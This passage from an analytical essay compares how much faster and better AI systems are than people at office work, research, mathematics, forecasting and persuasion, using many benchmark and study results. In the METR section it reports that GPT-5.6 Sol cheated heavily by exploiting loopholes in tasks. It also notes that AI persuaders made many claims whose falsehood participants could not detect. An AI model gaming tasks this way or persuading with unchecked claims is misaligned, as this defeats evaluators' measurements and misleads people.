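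Some of the formula's assumptions count against GPT-5. It assumes that the professional redoes the task from scratch whenever graders preferred the human version. But other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often judged the work usable but not as good, and they rated only about 29 percent of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, about 18 percent of all tasks, GPT-5's lead with one try would be a factor of 2.2. The formula also assumes that nobody checks the human's work. Adding the same 109 minutes of checking to the human's time raises the lead from a factor of 1.12 to 1.4.

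Other features of the study favour the model. The requests were complete and precise, and when OpenAI shortened them to 42 percent of their length by leaving out context, GPT-5 did worse. The study excluded tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on a company's own software. Win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily for longer ones. The formula also does not account for the harm a disastrous mistake can do, and experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic.

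### Research tasks with a score

Some research work has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a program runs, so people don't have to judge the result. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems of this kind. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same problems with the same amount of time. (An agent is a model that can run programs, look at the results and carry on for many steps.)

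With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but they gained less from each additional hour. Chess computers were once in a similar position, winning fast games while people still beat them at correspondence chess.

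Those agents are now two years old, and newer ones have beaten experts on several tasks with a fixed measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples speeding up the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

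Those numbers measure how good the result was. To convert them into a speed ratio, we would need to know either how long Claude took to reach a factor of 4 or how long a person would take to reach 52. A factor of 4 is two doublings and a factor of 52 is about 5.7, so a crude estimate is that a researcher would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52 if every doubling took equally long. The easy improvements usually come first, so the real figure is probably higher, and many researchers might never reach 52. Anthropic makes the model and also designed and ran the test.

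### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is given in hours, which refer to how long tasks take people and not to how fast the model works. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model attempts over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and METR records how often it finishes each one. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

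A time horizon measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how long the model runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in ten minutes or in twenty hours. Even AI companies blur this distinction. Anthropic's page, for example, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

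A horizon depends little on speed, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in the task. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

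The three figures come from the same attempts by the same model and differ only in the scoring rule, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. A measure of how fast the model worked would not have changed with the scoring rule.

Longer horizons still matter for speed comparisons, because a machine's speed can be compared with a human's only on tasks the machine can finish. To calculate the speed ratio, testers would have to divide the human time for each task by the model's running time, counting only the model's attempts that succeeded without cheating.

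### What longer reasoning adds

Models usually do better when they reason for longer, so a model that works faster than people can use some of the time it saves to improve its answers. Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and graders preferred the models' work more often as the effort increased.

On many tests the gain roughly follows a logarithmic curve:

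**accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)**

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. A test would produce this pattern if as many of its problems needed 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as needed 10,000 to 100,000.

Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems when it uses 10,000 tokens on each, and every tenfold increase in tokens raises that share by 10 percentage points. At 50 tokens a second, it takes 200 seconds per problem. With 100,000 tokens per problem, it would solve 60 percent but take 33 minutes on each. If a person needs five hours per problem, the model would go from being 90 times as fast as the person to 9 times as fast.

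With a chip ten times as fast, the operator could regain a 90-fold lead at the higher accuracy or have a 900-fold lead at the lower accuracy. Hardware a million times faster would allow six tenfold increases, and the formula would then put the model's score at 110 percent of the problems. The curve has to flatten before that, as the gains from extra search do in chess.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems Erdős posed, picked 68 that he considered both important and hard. No one had solved any of them as of August 2026. To get credit, a model must prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working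 time.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. One took 15 hours and $218, the other 16 hours and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets. Total spending rose about tenfold, from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000, and the number of solved problems rose from 2 to 5, a gain of about 4 percentage points. Epoch AI warns that this was not a controlled test, because the agent's setup varied and some problems got more attempts than others.

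If each tenfold increase in spending kept adding 4 percentage points, solving half of the problems would take about ten more such increases, or over a quadrillion dollars, though two data points are too few to establish a trend. A newer OpenAI model brought much faster progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by that model. A better model can help more than any affordable amount of extra thinking by an older one.

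The repeated attempts also show where extra effort helps. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Astra solved two of the problems on one attempt out of three. If its true chance of solving each was one in three, it would have a 98 percent chance of solving that problem at least once in ten attempts. On the problems it never solved, it failed in all 172 attempts. If its average chance on those had been 2 percent, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 3 percent. With ten times as many attempts, Astra might solve a few of these problems, but probably not most of them.

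Attempts can run in parallel, so ten can take no longer than one. Higher throughput can therefore replace serial speed if there is an easy way to find the attempt that worked. The proof checker Lean does this for proofs. For a business plan, someone would have to read all ten versions or trust another model to choose. For office tasks, OpenAI tried having GPT-5 pick the best of four drafts.

Newer models seem to need much less computation for the same result. On the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than o3 at about 1/5,600 of the cost per puzzle. The two scores may not come from the same set of puzzles, and cheaper chips and lower prices explain part of the drop in cost. But the drop is so large that the newer model probably also writes far fewer tokens.

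Developers have used the savings to give models more time to reason on harder work. GPT-5 took almost four times as long as GPT-4o on an office task and cost about eleven times as much (76 cents instead of 7). Astra's successful proofs took most of a day. Machines' speed lead over humans on the hardest tasks can therefore stay the same or shrink even as hardware gets faster.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

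One of the strongest cases for a large lead comes from software. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's models translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the models translated 535,496 lines of Zig and that he merged the new version 11 days after starting. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

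A year is 33 times as long as 11 days, but most of that speedup came from running many copies of Claude at once. Up to 64 copies worked at the same time, and together they wrote 690 million tokens. One copy writing 50 tokens a second would have needed 160 days just to produce that much text.

Each copy was probably slower than an engineer. If all 64 had run around the clock, they would have worked about 16,900 hours, while three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. On those figures, each copy did about a third as much per hour as an engineer. The copies may have been faster than that, since Sumner gives 64 as the peak number. Sixty-four engineers who split the work perfectly would have finished in about 17 days, but no company has 64 spare engineers who know Bun's code, while copies of a model are available at once. The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

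The task also suited machines unusually well. Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a third language, that made over a million checks on the new code. The old program served as a complete specification, and Sumner asked for a close translation, with improvements left for later. Most of the 1,448 files could be divided among different copies of the model. Two other copies reviewed each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong.

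Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of it compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the tests pass on six platforms. Sumner spent much of those 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when they went wrong. Early on, for example, several agents kept undoing one another's work.

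Work on the project continued after the code was merged. Sumner says the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and that 11 rounds of security review followed. Anthropic's Claude Code was the first product to use the new version, in a release of 17 June. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it contained the Rust version. The project took 45 days from its start to that release. If the human year would also have ended with the first product release, the mach​ine work was about 8 times as fast.

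The estimate of how long the work would take humans comes from one person, who had an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But he knows the code better than anyone and wrote Bun's first version himself in a year. Even if his estimate was off by a factor of two, the machine's lead would still be well above tenfold by the time of the merge.

### Hundreds of proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

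If a mathematician would need 1,000 hours for a typical result, or about six months of full-time work, a model that took three hours would be about 333 times faster. But that ratio leaves out the time the model spent on failed attempts. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours to produce 372 groups of results, or about 32 hours per group, which would make it about 31 times faster. The three hours measure computation, so the elapsed time could have been shorter or longer.

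The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two of the most striking results as exceptions to the standard procedure: a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland's reply that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

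No outside mathematicians had verified the results as a whole when OpenAI released them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours. One paper had a sign error that broke its argument, and two others depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

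By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the papers to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Only three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn so far, but few people can have read most of them closely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

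A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it was translated from. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours to find it and another 17 to translate it into Lean and check it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

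There is also a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes work was done in the 88 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If a solution builds on years of human work, the machine's running time is only part of the time needed to produce it.

Epoch AI's set of 68 Erdős problems is a useful check on the October release, because Bloom chose the problems in advance and Epoch AI reported every failure. OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, though Sutherland has asked it to. The best model of early September succeeded on 3 percent of its first attempts at the problems in Epoch AI's set.

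But the fixed budget also understates what models can do, because a model could find a proof and run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean. The translation can take far more work than finding the proof. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture filled 18 pages, while the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite.

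Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty. Within about two months, 17 problems on his list alone had been solved, including any that people solved without AI. Progress was much faster than you would expect from the first score, though three quarters of the list was still unsolved.

None of these results gives a speed ratio, because no person had ever solved the problems. Erdős died in 1996, so his problems are at least 30 years old, and Astra disproved one of them in 15 hours. Nobody worked on that problem continuously for 30 years, so dividing 30 years by 15 hours, which gives a factor of about 17,500, doesn't compare human and machine speed. A record of all the hours people had spent on it would give a lower limit on the human time. For most of the other problems on the list, there is no finishing time for either people or machines.

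### Research questions that people have answered

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had written but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions and knew the subject in detail, graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

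Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for running experiments, and full internet access. If its paper had matched the original, the agent would have done several months of human work in six days, making it perhaps 10 to 30 times faster.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

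Speed did not limit the agents. They rushed through their first exploration in a few hours and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten. Both finished hours early and had spent less than half of their budget for model use, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. A faster model would have had even more time left over.

More tokens did not help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments or starting again. In Bun's case, a failed test pointed to a particular fault that an agent could fix, but a review that calls the whole approach weak doesn't show an agent what to change.

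Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

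## How large the lead is in forecasting and persuasion

No procedure guarantees success at forecasting or persuasion. A forecaster has to judge what will happen before anyone can know, and a persuader has to guess what will persuade a particular listener. Success is also harder to check than in chess, where a game has a result within hours, or in mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof. Researchers can still measure forecasting by waiting to see which events happen, and persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation.

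### The Brier score

The most common measure of a forecast is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster can only say 70 percent about each of a long series of events. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, which means that 70 percent of these events do happen. Each one that happens costs 0.3² = 0.09, and each one that doesn't costs 0.7² = 0.49. The expected score is

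**0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21**

Thinking a million times faster would leave the score at 0.21, because the forecaster would just reach the same 70 percent sooner. To improve the score, the forecaster needs information that separates the more likely events from the less likely ones. If new evidence split the events into two equal groups, with chances of 90 and 50 percent, the expected scores would be 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17 on average. Speed can help indirectly, by letting the forecaster find more evidence before the deadline or work out more of what it implies.

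Some results use the Brier Index, which turns the same scores into percentages. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always guesses a 50 percent chance scores 50 percent on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100 percent.

### Machines against superforecasters

Superforecasters are the people with the best forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

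ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between superforecasters and AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so equally good forecasters would often show a gap this large by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. It is therefore plausible that these systems forecast as well as superforecasters, but the tests can't prove it.

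ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions, such as where a stock price will be on a given date, come automatically from public data series. They suit machines, which can look up large amounts of data and calculate how often similar things have happened. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking for these questions. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from other forecasting platforms. They more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

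Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Superforecasters are normally more accurate because they discuss their forecasts in teams and revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the 2024 forecasters would have done on 2026 questions, and it concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

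Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench showed systems the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price they had received, and none beat it after adjusting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but neither has been shown to improve on the market on these questions.

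The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the newest tournament and the earlier scores:

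| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave what actually happened a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a probability about a quarter of a percent lower.

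The professionals remain stronger as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The spring gap between the professionals and the bot team was also large on some questions. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin.

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. Entrants forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread. Hindustan Times cautions that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Entrants also earn points for staying close to the right answer over time, which favours bots because they can more easily follow the news constantly.

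### The time each side takes

Metaculus measured accuracy in these tournaments but did not time the two sides. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while the company FutureSearch quotes ten minutes and a few dollars. Ten minutes is about 1/1,000 of a calendar week, or 1/240 of a 40-hour working week. FutureSearch's bot came fifth in the Cup, so the quality may be similar, but nobody gave both sides the same commission and compared the results.

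A human forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen gives a smaller ratio in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, which is 80 times as fast if he works 40 hours. He mentions one bot that read election results in Amharic and another that watched Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels, which few human forecasters would do for a single question.

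Together these estimates put the speed ratio between 80 and 1,000, or two to three orders of magnitude. Both come from people with a stake in forecasting companies. Humans may also spend part of the week arranging the work and waiting for colleagues.

A single forecast can be even faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system had read 16 websites after two minutes, and after five it gave a 7 percent chance, a forecast nobody can score until 2040.

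This wait for results limits how fast human forecasters can learn, but machines can partly avoid it. A developer can give a model only the information available before a past event, let it forecast, then change its instructions and run it again on the same question. People can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget the outcome. Such tests need care, because the model may have learned the outcome in training.

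### Persuasion in written conversations

The largest comparison of human and machine persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

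The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were still less persuasive than the AI models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The table shows each group's effect minus that of the control conversation.

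| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, roughly 1.6 times as far as the elite debaters did and 2.7 times as far as the random workers did. These ratios are 0.2 and 0.4 orders of magnitude. The largest estimated effect for any individual human was 9.9 points.

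For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecisely measured, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing Claude's 21.3 pence by the two ends of that interval gives ratios of about 14 and 2. The difference of 14.7 pence between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

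### Speed or volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them 95 seconds to write. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, so the models wrote more than 500 times as fast. Their lead was nearly three orders of magnitude in writing speed but only 0.2 in persuasion.

To see how much of the advantage came from this difference, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI models write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait an average of 92 seconds before sending them. The models' advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7. Because the experiment changed length and delay together, it doesn't show which mattered more.

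The number of claims a persuader makes seems to matter more than raw speed. Across the experimental conditions, persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed opinions more. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

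But the number of claims can't fully explain the differences in persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 54 percent, which implies only four or five per conversation, without a statistically significant gain in persuasion. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better than they did.

Even if volume explains most of the advantage, faster hardware would add little, because the participant still has to read the replies. Reading 294 words at 240 words a minute takes 74 seconds, while the model responds in less than one second, so a model that wrote a thousand times faster would save less than a second per exchange.

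The experiment's rules also held the humans back somewhat. They couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, although real canvassers can do both. A debater with a file of well-researched paragraphs might close part of the gap. The results apply only to written conversations between strangers. Face-to-face meetings or messages from a trusted friend could turn out differently.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

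In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would not do much better than people at forecasting or persuasion. They argued that much of the error in both comes from the unpredictability of the world, and that trained people are already close to the best achievable results. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave a machine a great deal of room to improve. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their prediction about persuasion covered only getting people to act against their own interests.

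The forecasting results fit this prediction so far. The bots caught up with the professionals in about a year and have not clearly passed them. But two results close to zero could also mean that the bots are just now overtaking people. If the ceiling is real, the bots' scores should stay near zero as their models improve, and it will take several more tournaments to tell.

Some questions leave little room for better forecasts. Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of September 2025. Beforehand, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent. The market's estimate was a little over 90 percent, and that of an AI system tested by the Financial Times was below 90 for a time. The Federal Reserve cut rates, so the superforecasters' Brier score was a perfect 0. A forecast of 92 percent would have scored 0.006 and one of 88 percent 0.014. The superforecasters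 were right to be more confident, but no one could have beaten the market by more than about a hundredth of a point on that question.

The main counterargument is that the ceiling on accuracy depends on the information a forecaster has. In the earlier example, new evidence improved the best possible score from 0.21 to 0.17. The forecaster at Telling the Future now thinks that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. A machine has time to look up the historical record for almost every part of a forecast, so it could reach a ceiling that people can't within the deadline.

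Some evidence suggests that forecasting bots do better when they gather more information. Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. It also estimated that good software around a model, which handles tasks such as research, is worth about nine months of progress in the model itself. The finding about sources is a correlation, and it may arise because skilled developers both add sources and improve their bots in other ways. A direct test would give the same model different amounts of evidence and compare its scores.

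More computation doesn't have the same effect without better information or judgement. The combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots' −0.26. People also still seem to be better at some kinds of question. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

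The persuasion results are harder to reconcile with a low ceiling. Elite debaters with money at stake were much less persuasive than AI in the same conversations, so people were not near the limit, at least in text chats about policy. The experiments did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't against one's interests, and donating part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. An experiment that asked for larger donations or another substantial sacrifice would be a better test.

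### Whether small advantages compound

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that a machine may not need a large intellectual lead to win. They point out that groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The example is imperfect because smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped Spain defeat the Aztecs. But a small lead can still be enough where each gain provides the means for the next.

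Betting shows how this can work. Suppose a market prices an event at 50 percent and a trader correctly puts it at 55. The trader's expected Brier score is 0.2475, against 0.25 for the market, a difference almost too small to detect. If the trader finds many such bets and stakes 10 percent of their money each time, they will win about 55 of every 100. The money then grows by a factor of

**1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 1.65**

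After 1,000 bets, the bankroll would have grown about 150-fold. This assumes no fees, a market large enough to take ever bigger bets at the same price, and rivals who don't notice the mispricing. Once rivals have an equally good forecaster, the price moves to 55 percent and the advantage is gone.

Real results vary widely. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a gain of 55,000 times, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Luck probably played a part, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and people hear about such returns because they are exceptional. FutureSearch made 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder predicts that AI systems will soon dominate such markets. If they do, they will mostly be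 betting against each other, and each one's advantage should shrink.

AI's measured advantage in persuasion faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4, leaving AI with a lead of 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants who had talked to Claude did not give a detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser. A campaign could talk to the same people many times, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up.

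### Orders of magnitude on a bounded scale

A machine can't be hundreds of times more persuasive than a person on a scale that ends at 100, even if it can produce a forecast hundreds of times faster. The elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, so a persuader ten times as effective would have to move them by 83, which is impossible if the listener starts above 17. Forecasting accuracy has a similar limit, because a forecaster can improve on always saying 50 percent by at most 0.25 on the Brier score, and most of that gain is unavailable if the events are hard to predict.

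For both skills, the margin in points is a less misleading measure of the lead than a ratio of errors, which depends mostly on the questions asked. By that ratio, a Brier score of 0.002 would be two orders of magnitude better than 0.2. In the interest-rate example, the superforecasters' error was zero and the market's was a few thousandths, so the ratio would make the superforecasters infinitely better.

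One measure of forecasting skill that allows large ratios is how far ahead a forecaster can predict reliably. The superforecasters in the 2015 study were as reliable at 300 days as ordinary forecasters were at 60, a factor of five. A machine that was as reliable at 3,000 days as superforecasters are at 300 would lead them by one order of magnitude. This is impossible for some subjects, such as the weather, where forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. The limit for politics and economics is unknown, and scoring a single forecast made 3,000 days ahead would take more than eight years.

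## What faster thinking still has to wait for

A forecaster who thinks a thousand times faster than a rival still has to wait just as long to learn whether the forecast was right. Most work involves some waiting, and the share of total time spent waiting limits how much the whole job speeds up when thinking gets faster.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind this rule in 1967, when engineers hoped to gain speed by adding processors. If a fraction *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

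**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a ten-hour job consists of nine hours of thinking and one of waiting. Thinking ten times faster cuts the job to 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. Thinking a million times faster cuts it to just over an hour, which is almost ten times faster. Faster thinking can't shorten the job any further than that, because the hour of waiting remains.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this arithmetic to argue that AI systems will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He writes that if engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. That is true only if the remaining processes take a tenth of the original running time. If they take a thousandth of it, the algorithm can become up to 1,000 times faster.

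A job can finish a million times faster only if the parts that don't speed up take no more than a millionth of the original time, which is 29 milliseconds for an eight-hour task.

### One model at two speeds

In July 2026 Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval's office tasks at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode. Because the model and its agent software were the same in both runs, the test shows fairly directly how faster token generation affects a whole task. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the tasks finished 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode with no loss of quality. This is Cerebras's own measurement of its hardware.

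Taking OpenAI's figure for Ultrafast, "up to" 14 times the standard speed, at face value gives

**1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14, so p ≈ 0.88**

On this estimate, a task that took 100 minutes at standard speed consisted of 88.5 minutes of token generation and 11.5 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cut token generation to 6.3 minutes. If generating tokens took no time, the task would still take 11.5 minutes, 8.7 times faster than at standard speed.

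The words "up to" make this limit very uncertain. If the tokens in the test came less than 14 times faster on average, they must have taken up a larger share of the original time to produce the same result:

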